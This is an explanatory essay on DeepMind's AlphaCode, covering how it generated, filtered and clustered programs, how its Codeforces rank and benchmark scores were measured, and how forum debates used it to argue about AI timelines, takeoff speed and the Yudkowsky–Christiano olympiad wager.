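# AlphaCode and the debate on AI timelines, February to April 2022

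## What AlphaCode did and how its rank was measured

AlphaCode is a computer program that reads the English description of a programming-contest problem and writes code to solve it. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced it on 2 February 2022. In simulations of ten recent contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts weekly programming competitions, AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) described this as the first time an AI system had reached a competitive level in such contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical account.

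The result also interested people with little interest in programming contests, because of what it might imply about AI timelines. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to different dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Programming is especially relevant to these estimates because systems that can code might one day write and improve themselves, a possibility Li and colleagues mention under the heading of advanced AI risks.

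Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. It grew out of the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of its members decided years ago that AI would greatly affect humanity's future. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a smaller sister site for research on keeping powerful AI in line with human values. The two sites share a database, but only about 50 to 100 members can post to the Alignment Forum without review, according to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Metaculus is a site where users make numerical forecasts on questions such as when AGI will arrive. The site combines these into a community prediction, and each question has written criteria, set in advance, for how it will be resolved.

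### From problem statement to submission

Entrants in a programming contest typically get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve them. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which pair an input with the right output. A server then runs every submitted program on a much larger set of hidden tests. Entrants learn whether they passed, and they incur penalties for wrong submissions and for time taken.

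Li and colleagues print in full a problem called "Backspace", rated 1500 for difficulty on a scale from 800 to 3500. Someone types a string, s, from left to right, and in place of any letter may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter of the text so far. The program must print YES if the result can be a second string, t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be up to 100,000 letters long and the time limit is two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would take too long.

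AlphaCode's solution, 26 lines of Python, compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one step left in each. If they don't, the last letter of s must be removed, and pressing Backspace instead of typing it also deletes the letter before it, so s loses two letters. For example, if s is "ababa" and the other string is "bb", the final "a" does not match "b", so "ba" is removed and "aba" remains. Repeating the step leaves "a", which does not match "b" either, so the answer is NO.

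AlphaCode found those lines through a long and rather wasteful search. In the first stage, pre-training, Li and colleagues trained transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, on 715 GB of public code in a dozen programming languages from the hosting site GitHub. The models learned to predict the next piece of a file from what came before it. The largest had 41 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but its training ended early for lack of computing resources.

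The team then fine-tuned the model on CodeContests, a dataset it had built. The training set holds 13,328 contest problems, most with hundreds of correct and incorrect human submissions. The team labelled each submission as correct or incorrect, and at contest time always gave the model the "correct" label. It also used a training method called GOLD, because a contestant needs only one working solution, whereas ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution in the data. GOLD weights the learning signal from each token (a symbol or fragment of a word) by the probability that the model already gives it, so the model learns more from solutions to which it already gives a fair probability and less from the rest.

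CodeContests also separates its problems by date, because contestants often publish their solutions after a contest and a model could remember them. All training material was public by 14 July 2021, the validation problems (for tuning the system) appeared between then and 20 September, and the test problems came later. Li and colleagues checked the precaution by taking one solution from each training problem and trying them all on the validation problems. This copying solved 4.1% of the validation problems when they split the problems at random and none when they split them by date.

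For a new problem, AlphaCode then writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Variety matters more than the quality of any one attempt. Difficulty ratings and topic tags do not exist while a contest is running, so the system attaches random ones, and different labels lead the same model to write different kinds of program. This is why *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, a commentary on the release, reproduces a prompt for Backspace with a difficulty rating of 1200, although the real rating is 1500.

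AlphaCode runs each program on the problem's example tests and discards any that fails one, which removes about 99% of them. For Backspace, the tests are four pairs of strings with the answers YES, NO, NO and YES. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passes, but on many others thousands do, and AlphaCode may submit only ten.

To choose among the remaining programs, a second model generates new test inputs from the problem description. Nobody knows the right outputs, and some of the inputs are invalid, but that does not matter much. AlphaCode runs the programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs into clusters. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways.

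This procedure depends heavily on the example tests. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, estimated that without them the success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants could usually manage with a little more work. His estimate is plausible, because if one sample in a hundred passes the filter, ten submissions picked at random will rarely include a good one. Li and colleagues also found that, without filtering, drawing more samples brought no improvement. Davis called the system astonishing, but added that people had written the selection code by hand, with little machine learning in it.

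### Ten simulated contests

To rank AlphaCode against people, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They simulated AlphaCode's participation after the contests had ended, assuming that 7,500 of Google's AI chips worked on each contest for its whole duration, and sent the chosen programs to Codeforces for judging. They then used the number of problems solved, the simulated time of each solution and the number of wrong attempts to work out where AlphaCode would have placed on the official scoreboard.

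AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, meaning that 54.3% of competitors did better, which put it slightly below the middle. Its rank ranged from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. The 54.3% figure is an average of three runs, which came out at 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The second and third runs reused the programs from the first in a different order and clustered them again, so the three results probably vary less than those of fully independent runs would have.

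AlphaCode reached this rank by solving only a few problems. In the first run it solved fifteen across the ten contests, twelve of them with difficulty ratings of 1100 or lower. In Codeforces contest 1608, it solved only the easiest problem, in a simulated two minutes, and still finished ahead of more than half the field.

AlphaCode's rank in that contest also depends heavily on its assumed speed. The same solution would have placed it in the top 43.6% with no time penalty, but only in the top 95.7% with the largest possible penalty. Over all ten contests, the corresponding limits are 48.4% and 77.2%. Li and colleagues think the true rank is much closer to the better limit, because both people and AlphaCode tend to submit their solutions early. This seems reasonable for a system with thousands of chips. With far fewer chips, AlphaCode would submit later and rank lower.

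One adjustment slightly favoured AlphaCode. For problems that accept several correct answers, the team replaced the example output in the problem statement with the one that human solutions most often produce, which a live entrant could not have known. This affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

The team also estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating, which, like a chess Elo rating, rises and falls with a competitor's results. They replayed the ten contests in order, updated the rating after each, and got 1238. On the day of the announcement, the Codeforces user Una_Shem, who pointed readers to the three accounts with AlphaCode's submissions, estimated the rating at about 1300. For comparison, Together AI, a company that trains open models, later listed a rating of 1991 for OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024.

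AlphaCode's rating of 1238 is higher than that of 72% of the users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, even though its average place in contests was below the middle. The two figures compare it with different groups. Its place in a contest is relative to the people who entered that contest, while the 72% is relative to everyone active in the six months, however rarely they competed. Li and colleagues suspect that stronger competitors enter more often, which could explain the difference. Suppose that 100 strong users enter every contest and 300 weaker users each enter one contest in three. Each contest then has 100 strong entrants and about 100 weak ones. A program better than all the weak users and worse than all the strong ones would finish near the middle every time, yet it would outrank three quarters of the active users.

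Neither figure describes programmers in general. DeepMind wrote that AlphaCode had placed "at about the level of the median competitor" and was "far from winning competitions". Davis objected to a headline that equated AlphaCode with an average human programmer, a claim DeepMind had never made. People who enter Codeforces contests for pleasure are a small, self-selected group, and most working programmers would presumably do worse on such puzzles. But contest problems are also short and self-contained and come with examples of the right answer, unlike most of what programmers do for a living. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". The version of the paper that *Science* published in December 2022 was more modest still. According to Gizmodo, it likened AlphaCode's performance to that of a "novice programmer" with a few months to a year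 of training.

### Scores on fixed sets of problems

Earlier AI systems had not taken part in the contests, so Li and colleagues compared AlphaCode with them on APPS, a 2021 benchmark of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. OpenAI's code-writing model Codex already had scores on APPS. The table gives the share of problems solved with five submissions.

| Model | Programs sampled per problem | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
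|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 1,000 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 1,000 | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 50,000 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

With the same number of samples, a much smaller AlphaCode model solved about one and a half times as many of the harder problems as Codex, but far fewer of the easy ones. With fifty times as many samples, it solved between two and three times as many of the harder problems. AlphaCode had an advantage because Li and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the APPS training problems, while Codex had seen only a single example. It also had a disadvantage because APPS lacks some of the information that AlphaCode uses, so the team had to leave out clustering and several of their training techniques, and they did not try the 41-billion-parameter model.

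The most widely repeated figure was AlphaCode's solve rate on CodeContests, where its best model solved 34.2% of held-out problems. Li and colleagues set this beside earlier solve rates of around 1 to 5% on existing datasets. The gap is at least sixfold, but the rates aren't comparable because the earlier models had never run on CodeContests. They had faced different problems and tests, and had drawn at most about a thousand samples per problem, while AlphaCode drew a million. The tests in the older datasets were also less strict. When the team checked 50 accepted solutions by hand, 60% of those on APPS were wrong, compared with 4% on CodeContests. The stricter tests make AlphaCode's score more impressive, if anything. The APPS scores are the better guide to how much AlphaCode had improved on Codex.

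The 34.2% is also a validation figure. It represents about 40 of 117 problems solved, and the team had used the same problems to tune the system. The same model solved 29.6% of the 165 test problems, with 100,000 samples per problem instead of a million. With 100,000 samples it solved 31.8% of the validation problems, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a different mix of problems and partly to some overfitting.

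Both scores also include programs that a real contest would have rejected for being too slow. When the team checked accepted CodeContests solutions by hand, 46% were either wrong or too slow. The effect is visible in the scores for the hardest problems. The largest model apparently solved 31.6% of the eight validation problems rated 3200 and above, but only 7.8% of the easier ones rated between 2400 and 2700. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) independently tested AlphaCode's published solutions to 22 problems and found the same weakness. On the largest inputs that the problem statements allow, 8 of the 22 C++ programs failed to finish within five seconds. The contest ranking does not have this fault, because Codeforces judged the programs submitted for it with its own tests and time limits.

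## Whether the result was a surprise and whether the method would scale

Whether AlphaCode's rank should shorten someone's timelines depends partly on what they had expected. In 2021 most people discussing the matter expected a weaker result, although one of them had already outlined the method.

In June 2021, when LessWrong readers were looking at code from GPT-J, a free language model with six billion parameters, one wrote that superhuman competitive programming no longer seemed ridiculous to pursue. There was little evidence for this. GPT-Neo, a smaller relative of GPT-J, passed nearly 20% of the test cases on introductory APPS problems in five attempts. But a solution has to pass every test, and by that standard Li and colleagues list GPT-Neo as solving 5.5% of the introductory problems and none at competition level. Another reader imagined that within ten to twenty years a language model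 might guide a search for functions that fit a description and pass all the tests. AlphaCode, which works in roughly this way, appeared eight months later.

Later in 2021 the Codeforces user dpaleka tried OpenAI's Codex on a beginners' contest that was newer than the model. The easiest problem, "Dislike of Threes", asks for the k-th positive integer that is not divisible by 3 and does not end in 3. Codex solved it on the second submission, after dpaleka reworded "end in the digit 3", which the model kept treating as "contain the digit 3". The next problem required an idea, and Codex produced working code only when dpaleka pasted in the organisers' published explanation of the solution. dpaleka guessed that a much more powerful solver would exist by about 2026. Several commenters thought even that was optimistic. One doubted that such models could solve the second problem of a mid-level contest,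 and another thought that reliably solving the fourth would be about as hard as building a general intelligence.

AlphaCode arrived about four years ahead of those expectations. Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, told DeepMind that the results had exceeded his own.

### Reactions in February 2022

The main LessWrong post on AlphaCode began by asking readers to guess the system's rank before reading on. Its author, who was still working through the paper, was surprised and "quite troubled" by the speed of progress, and thought that many people should shorten their timelines. But the author did not see a breakthrough on the scale of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaCode did about twice as well as Codex on APPS, and the author guessed that the difference might be threefold in a fairer comparison.

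A reader who claimed no expertise asked whether AGI was now much nearer. Someone replied that the result shortens timelines for people whom it surprised, by an amount that depends on what they believed before. When pressed for a number, this person offered "a few months to a year", but admitted to not really knowing and to having started with longer timelines than most of the site. The figure is one person's rough estimate, but two people who agree about everything AlphaCode did can still rightly change their forecasts by different amounts if one of them expected the result.

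The same reader, a worried newcomer, asked whether AI could now build itself. The reply was that solving small puzzles after many tries is a long way from modifying the kind of code AlphaCode is made of. Li and colleagues give the possibility of AI building itself two sentences near the end of their paper. One LessWrong reader was pleased to see DeepMind acknowledge the risk and wanted to hear how the result had changed the company's own views. Søren Elverlin took a middle position in a comment on the blog of quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson. If he were hiring a person to improve AlphaCode, he wrote, he would count the skills it had shown as "relevant, though not central".

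Aaronson himself was much more excited than LessWrong. Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, worked through the example problems by hand and compared his solutions with the machine's. One of them wraps a system of equations in a story about singers. With four singers, the task is to find positive whole numbers w, x, y and z such that

- w + 2x + 3y + 4z = a
- 4w + x + 2y + 3z = b
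- 3w + 4x + y + 2z = c
- 2w + 3x + 4y + z = d

The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of singers. A quicker method starts by adding all four equations, which gives ten times the total S = w + x + y + z, so S is known. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 4w − S = b − a, so w = (S + b − a)/4, and the other unknowns follow in the same way. If any of them isn't a positive whole number, the answer is NO. AlphaCode had to work out the equations from the story and then solve them quickly, and Aaronson confirmed that its program runs in linear time.

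Aaronson also listed the obvious complaints: the million candidate programs, the huge training set, the two thirds of problems left unsolved, and the artificial setting in which every problem comes with examples. He told his readers to forget them, because compared with the AI of his student days, complaining about AlphaCode was like complaining about the grammar of a dog that could hold conversations in English. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, suggested in the comments that the dog spoke eloquent paragraphs but could not reason over longer stretches any better than other dogs. Another commenter found OpenAI's olympiad mathematics result, also from early February, more striking. Aaronson answered that OpenAI's system started from a formal statement that people had prepared, whereas AlphaCode started from plain English.

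There was little discussion of AlphaCode on LessWrong. Apart from the main post, the site's listings for 2 to 6 February show only one other post clearly about it, an experiment with GPT-3 that drew 7 points and 8 comments, while a post on OpenAI's mathematics result drew 78 points and 27 comments. AlphaCode got one line in the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Programmers were more interested. The Codeforces announcement by Una_Shem, where one of the most popular replies was "AI is such a noob", reached a score of 3,037 votes, and Aaronson's post drew 259 responses.

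### Three objections

The GPT-3 experiment was meant to show that little had changed since OpenAI released the model in 2020. GPT-3 is a general text predictor with no special training for code, yet it wrote correct programs for a handful of simple prompts. The experimenter concluded that AlphaCode's advantage came from "fine-tuning and filtering tricks". Others replied that the prompts were trivial or had probably appeared in the training data, and that contest problems are far harder. They also pointed out that AlphaCode does not build on GPT-3, which is larger than any AlphaCode model, and the experimenter conceded this.

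The objection is wrong if it means that nothing had changed, since earlier language models solved almost no contest problems, but it is largely right about where the improvement came from. Li and colleagues report that a stripped-down version of their model performs about as well as Codex. In their billion-parameter model, changes to the training and the clustering step together raised the solve rate from 15.2% to 24.1% at 100,000 samples per problem. How much this matters for timelines depends on whether such gains carry over to other work. The main LessWrong post expressed doubt that they would. Filtering in particular needs example tests, which most programming jobs don't supply.

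Another reader thought the comparison with human contestants meant little because time limits hold people back in a contest. This reader argued that any decent programmer could solve all six problems of a typical contest in a week instead of two and a half hours. For AlphaCode, the nearest equivalent to extra time is more submissions. When Li and colleagues lifted the limit of ten, its average rank improved only from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, while its submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to about 29. Someone replied that some people would never find certain solutions however long they had, but also expected AlphaCode to compare worse without a time limit.

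The figures support the objection. A week is about 67 times as long as two and a half hours. Giving AlphaCode 67 times as many samples would raise its solve rate by about eight percentage points, at the rate worked out below. A competent person with a week to think would presumably improve far more. AlphaCode's rank therefore partly reflects how little its human competitors could do in two and a half hours.

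Some people in the effective altruism movement had expected that training on ordinary prose would keep helping models to code. One LessWrong reader saw strong evidence against this in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who pre-trained the same billion-parameter model on different data and then fine-tuned each version on contest problems.

| Pre-training data | Solved with 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
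|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| MassiveText (mostly prose, some code) | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| GitHub code in all languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

A second reader was not surprised. Pre-training on prose gives a model a head start, but the advantage shrinks as the model trains on more data from the actual task, and 715 GB of code is enough to erase it. Pre-training still reduces the computing needed, however. DeepMind already had Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and this reader thought AlphaCode would have done better if the team had started with it. Nobody in the thread knew why the team hadn't. The project may have begun before Gopher existed, or used up its computing allowance by the time Gopher was ready.

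The experiment is weaker evidence against training on prose than the first reader thought. It did not test prose and the full code collection together, and the gap between the last two rows shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.3 as the number of samples grows. On Metaculus' *In 2025, will code generating AI have been pre-trained* (2022), 35 forecasters also leaned towards prose, putting the chance that such an AI would have learned from a natural-language corpus at 73%.

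### How many samples would it take?

The most serious doubt concerned the method's use of brute force. Davis saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in it, and expected the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with the length of the program. If 20 lines take a million samples, then 200 lines, a normal assignment for a second-year student, might take 10^60. He added that nobody could be sure without trying. In March he also worried that AlphaCode might fail if the input layout changed, since all the problems he had looked at used the same one, with the number of tests on the first line.

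A colleague of Aaronson made the same point about length, and Aaronson added it to his post. Aaronson compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction, which can do something remarkable but loses its signal exponentially as the computation gets longer. He and Davis disagreed less than their tone suggests, because both found the result astonishing and saw a limit on the size of program the method could reach.

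Li and colleagues measured how the solve rate grows with k, the number of programs sampled per problem. The figures below are solve rates on their 117 validation problems with ten submissions allowed, a measure they call 10@k.

| Programs sampled per problem (k) | 9 billion parameters | 41 billion parameters | 41 billion, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
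| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The share of problems solved grows roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same number of percentage points. For the best system, three tenfold increases added 13.2 points, an average of 4.4 each. At that rate, gaining the remaining 65.8 points to reach 100% would take another 15 tenfold increases, or 10^21 programs per problem. Li and colleagues, who had already assumed 7,500 chips per contest, write that the costs "quickly become prohibitive".

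The exponent is very uncertain. The last tenfold increase in samples added only 2.4 points, and at that rate it would take 27 more such increases, but 2.4 points is only about three problems. On the separate test problems, the average gain per tenfold increase was 6.6 points, which would lower the requirement to around 10^16 samples, still far more than anyone could afford.

A commenter on LessWrong reached a similar conclusion with a formula in which the percentage of problems solved is C × log₂(1 + k), where k is the number of samples and C is roughly the gain in percentage points each time k doubles. If C is 1, solving every problem takes about 10^30 samples. AlphaCode's results put C at about 2, which lowers the number to about 10^15. If C were 10, about a thousand samples would be enough, and if it were 20, about thirty. The commenter found AlphaCode's scaling poor and not very frightening,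 but would have been "scared or even terrified" if one or two new ideas raised C that far.

The argument therefore depends on whether C can rise. Li and colleagues found that it does: larger models gain more from each tenfold increase in samples, and can therefore match a smaller model with far fewer. In the table, the two models without clustering start with equal scores, and by a million samples the larger is 1.7 points ahead. Interpolating between the rows, it reaches the smaller model's best score with about a third as many programs. The saving is real but small for a model four and a half times the size. Alexander Kruel, commenting on Aaronson's blog, replied to such doubts that the 41-billion-parameter model had not finished training and that much larger language models already existed. The LessWrong commenter thought that doubling the model and all its resources would probably not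 raise the results by even half. On the evidence available in February 2022, this was the more likely outcome, at least for increases in size alone.

Davis's estimate of 10^60 tries for a 200-line program also depends on the quality of the model. A crude calculation assumes that the model gets each line right with a fixed probability, independently of the others. At 50% per line, a 20-line program takes about a million tries and a 200-line program about 10^60, matching Davis's figures. The 200-line program takes about 1.4 billion tries at 90% per line, and seven or eight at 99%. The number of tries grows exponentially with program length in every case, but for a reliable model the growth hardly matters at 200 lines.

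### What later systems did

Size and general ability were not enough to solve contest problems at first. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, well below AlphaCode's estimated 1238, although GPT-4 was a much more capable general model than any available when AlphaCode appeared. hxu10 (2023), who relayed the figure to other Codeforces users, was proud that their hobby was among the hardest obstacles left for such models. The comparison supports those who had credited AlphaCode's rank to its specialised training and search, because GPT-4 had nothing comparable for contests.

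Later that year Google DeepMind combined the two approaches. AlphaCode 2 kept the sampling, filtering and clustering but used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to write the programs. Google reported that it solved 43% of a set of recent contest problems, against 25% for the original, and estimated that it would have beaten 85% of entrants. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase in samples, the original system would have needed roughly 10,000 times as many samples to gain those 18 points. Li and colleagues had predicted that better models would have this effect, but the effect they measured was much smaller. The result also supports the LessWrong reader who had wanted AlphaCode to start from a general language model.

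Codeforces users were suspicious of one showcased solution, to a problem rated 3200, because it closely resembled the published answer. A member of the team replied that they had taken great care to keep such material out of the training data, and that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly all the problems it had trained on but far fewer of the new ones. That gap is some evidence against widespread leakage, but it doesn't rule out leakage of this one solution. Many users wanted to see the system compete in live contests, where leakage would not be a concern.

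The next advance came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024 had a rating at least 650 points above AlphaCode's. Progress was fast partly because a computer can check whether a program works, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct solutions and train it on the results. In 2022 a commenter on Aaronson's blog had doubted that programming offered an obvious equivalent of the games that Go programs play against themselves, but automatic checking later provided much of what was missing.

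In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading competition for university teams. The blogger lngnmn2, in *deepmind and openai win gold*, called this amazing but attributed it to memorising more convoluted material without understanding it. Li and colleagues had tested a version of that claim on AlphaCode. They took 100 of its correct solutions and searched its training data for the longest passages that also appeared there. The shared passages were mostly routine code for reading input, and human solutions overlapped with the data at similar rates. Memorising old solutions is even less likely to explain a gold medal, because the organisers write new problems for each contest.

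## What the result said about gradual or sudden progress

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It could be gradual or sudden ("hard") whether it begins in 2030 or in 2080, so how abruptly AGI changes the world is a separate question from how soon it arrives. LessWrong readers also tried to use AlphaCode as evidence about takeoff, mostly by asking which of two people's views it supported.

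### Two pictures of takeoff

The two were Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. MIRI published a series of their conversations in late 2021. In the comments under one of them, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky summarized their disagreement by saying that his own story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's like "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly".

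Christiano's test for gradual progress was whether world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and he expected that it would. He argued, largely on economic grounds, that big jumps happen where few people have tried, but that once a technology is worth a lot of money, many teams work on it and use up the easy gains. He therefore expected any AI that could transform the world in a day to come years after one that could do it in a month.

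Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay on trend until an AI crossed some threshold. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in design can make an enormous difference to the outcome. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron in 22,000 is left. At 1.001, the number grows 22,000-fold instead. Christiano agreed that AI would speed up AI research, but he expected the acceleration to be visible as it built up, with the pace of research doubling in perhaps a year, then in six months, then in three.

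The two questions are separate, but a person's answer to one affects how they read evidence on the other. If Christiano is right, years of economic upheaval should come before the most powerful AI. A quiet economy would then be a reason to think such AI is not imminent, but it would be very weak evidence about timing if Yudkowsky is right.

### Small improvements, fast arrival

The main LessWrong post on AlphaCode argued that the result favoured Christiano, because "tons of small improvements" had added up to a large gain. A single change with the same effect would have favoured Yudkowsky. A reader objected that faster progress surely meant a faster takeoff, as Yudkowsky expected. The author agreed that the speed looked more like Yudkowsky's world, but said the way it had come about looked more like Christiano's. A commenter then wanted to drop both names and use more specific terms.

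That was good advice, because neither argument separates the two views well. Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as an example of sudden progress precisely because DeepMind had combined so many pieces in one system. Christiano did not rule out fast progress on neglected problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky had confronted him with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about a quarter of the play its predecessor seemed to need. Christiano answered that few people had worked on that problem, and that he would be properly surprised only by a leap in a crowded field with much at stake. Contest programming in 2021 was not such a field, since the APPS benchmark was less than a year old and nobody was making money from solving its problems.

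Li and colleagues ran a better test, an ablation in which they added AlphaCode's techniques one at a time to a plain model with a billion parameters. The table shows the share of validation problems solved with ten submissions.

| Techniques, added in order | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Practice at filling in hidden parts of the input | 6.6% | 20.7% |
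| Tempering (rescaling the model's probabilities in training) | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Topic tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 28.4% |

At a million samples, the six techniques together added 8.8 percentage points. Clustering supplied nearly half of that, and none of the other five added more than 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error for each step. Increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million, without any of the techniques, added 12.9 points. The split depends on which gain is counted first, because the techniques and the extra samples reinforce each other. If the techniques are counted first, they add 5.5 points at a thousand samples, and sampling adds the other 16.2. Sampling therefore accounts for 59% to 75% of the total rise. Still, with all six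 techniques, the model matches the plain model's million-sample score using only about 18,000 samples.

So the LessWrong author was right about the small improvements but left out the larger part, which was computing power. That also fits Christiano's view that progress is gradual, since the number of samples can be increased gradually. Filtering, which is missing from the table, looks more like a threshold, because extra samples are useless without it. This is closer to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that the decisive AI might simply be the first thing that improved with more computing. But OpenAI had already used filtering with Codex, whose score on competition-level APPS problems rose from 0.09% to 3.08% when OpenAI chose its five submissions from a thousand filtered samples. On this evidence, AlphaCode came about the way Christiano described, by extending a known method.

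However, an ablation doesn't show how progress unfolded over time. DeepMind took these steps in private and announced them together, so people outside the company saw a program go from no contest rank to the middle of the field. Measuring progress by rank exaggerates the jump, since solving a single problem could be enough to beat half the field.

Commenters on the 2021 conversation had already argued over whether GPT-3 was gradual or sudden progress. Matthew Barnett pointed out that its score on a standard test of text prediction was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had cared about that score, and that people were shocked by what the model could do, which nobody had predicted from the trend line. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen. The point is fair for AlphaCode too, because a smooth curve gives limited warning if nobody knows where on it the important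 abilities lie.

Barnett had also suggested a bet on APPS, but the two men agreed on a bet about mathematics instead. If they had bet on APPS, AlphaCode would have settled part of their disagreement within months.

### The olympiad wager

On the day DeepMind announced AlphaCode, OpenAI reported that a language model had proved several problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

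Both olympiad proofs ended with a call to a Lean procedure that proves inequalities from facts supplied to it. The model chose those facts, such as that the squares of b − a, c − b and c − a cannot be negative. In a simple case, adding those three squares and halving the sum proves that a² + b² + c² is at least ab + bc + ca. One LessWrong reader thought that Lean did most of the proving. Another replied that a hint of ten symbols, each with 10 to 100 possibilities, still has to be found among 10^10 to 10^20 combinations.

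The news prompted Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, to restate forecasts from the previous November. Yudkowsky had said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI won the olympiad in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of that at about 1%, then gave less than 4% for a gold medal by the end of 2025. When a commenter reported that the Metaculus forecast was about 8%, Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano then looked through past contests, found that solving four of the six problems earned gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his gold medal forecast to 8%. He kept his forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number 6, at 4%. Both forecasts covered the 2022 to 2025 contests and required the AI to be built before the contest.

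Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to around 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He estimated timelines and takeoff separately, and a gold medal would roughly double the odds in each case.

The scoring follows from the two forecasts. Whoever gave the higher probability to what happened gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

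- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. An eighth of a bit would give Christiano 1.1 times the weight. The stakes are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither. A commenter thought doubling was far too strong for a question neither man had thought much about, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

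He also acknowledged that the wager had little bearing on the main dispute. It tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, one with almost no trend to extrapolate, little past investment and little economic value. The same reservations apply to AlphaCode.

One commenter, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another elite contest, used AlphaCode to make a forecast. The commenter thought existing methods could already solve most olympiad geometry problems once somebody had translated them into algebra. If a contest had two geometry problems, an AI would then need to solve an easy combinatorics problem (one about counting or arranging things) and a medium-difficulty problem in algebra or number theory to win gold. The commenter saw combinatorics as the obstacle, but "given the recent progress on coding problems as in AlphaCode" put the chance that AI could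 solve the easy ones by 2024 at over 50%. The inference is reasonable because many contest-programming puzzles are combinatorial, though programs, unlike proofs, can be tested on examples. The commenter concluded that gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, and that Christiano had set the two probabilities too close together.

### The outcome in 2025

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. Both solved an easy combinatorics problem but missed number 6, a hard one, so the former medallist had been right about the gap. The evidence that Christiano conceded is a later comment under his post that a betting market on the question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

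Yudkowsky earned his bit only relative to Christiano. The wager rewarded a greater readiness to be surprised, and plenty of people had more of it than he did. The market opened at 58% in 2022, and one early trader bet it down to 40%. A forecaster who had stayed at 40% would have gained another 1.3 bits on Yudkowsky.

The medal was also not a sudden leap. Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that solving a fifth added little. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and an earlier Google model had solved one rated 30 that spring. The sixth problem was rated 50, one of only three problems with that rating since 2000, and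 no system found the right answer. The contest therefore had no problem that was hard enough to reveal a new ability but still within the systems' reach.

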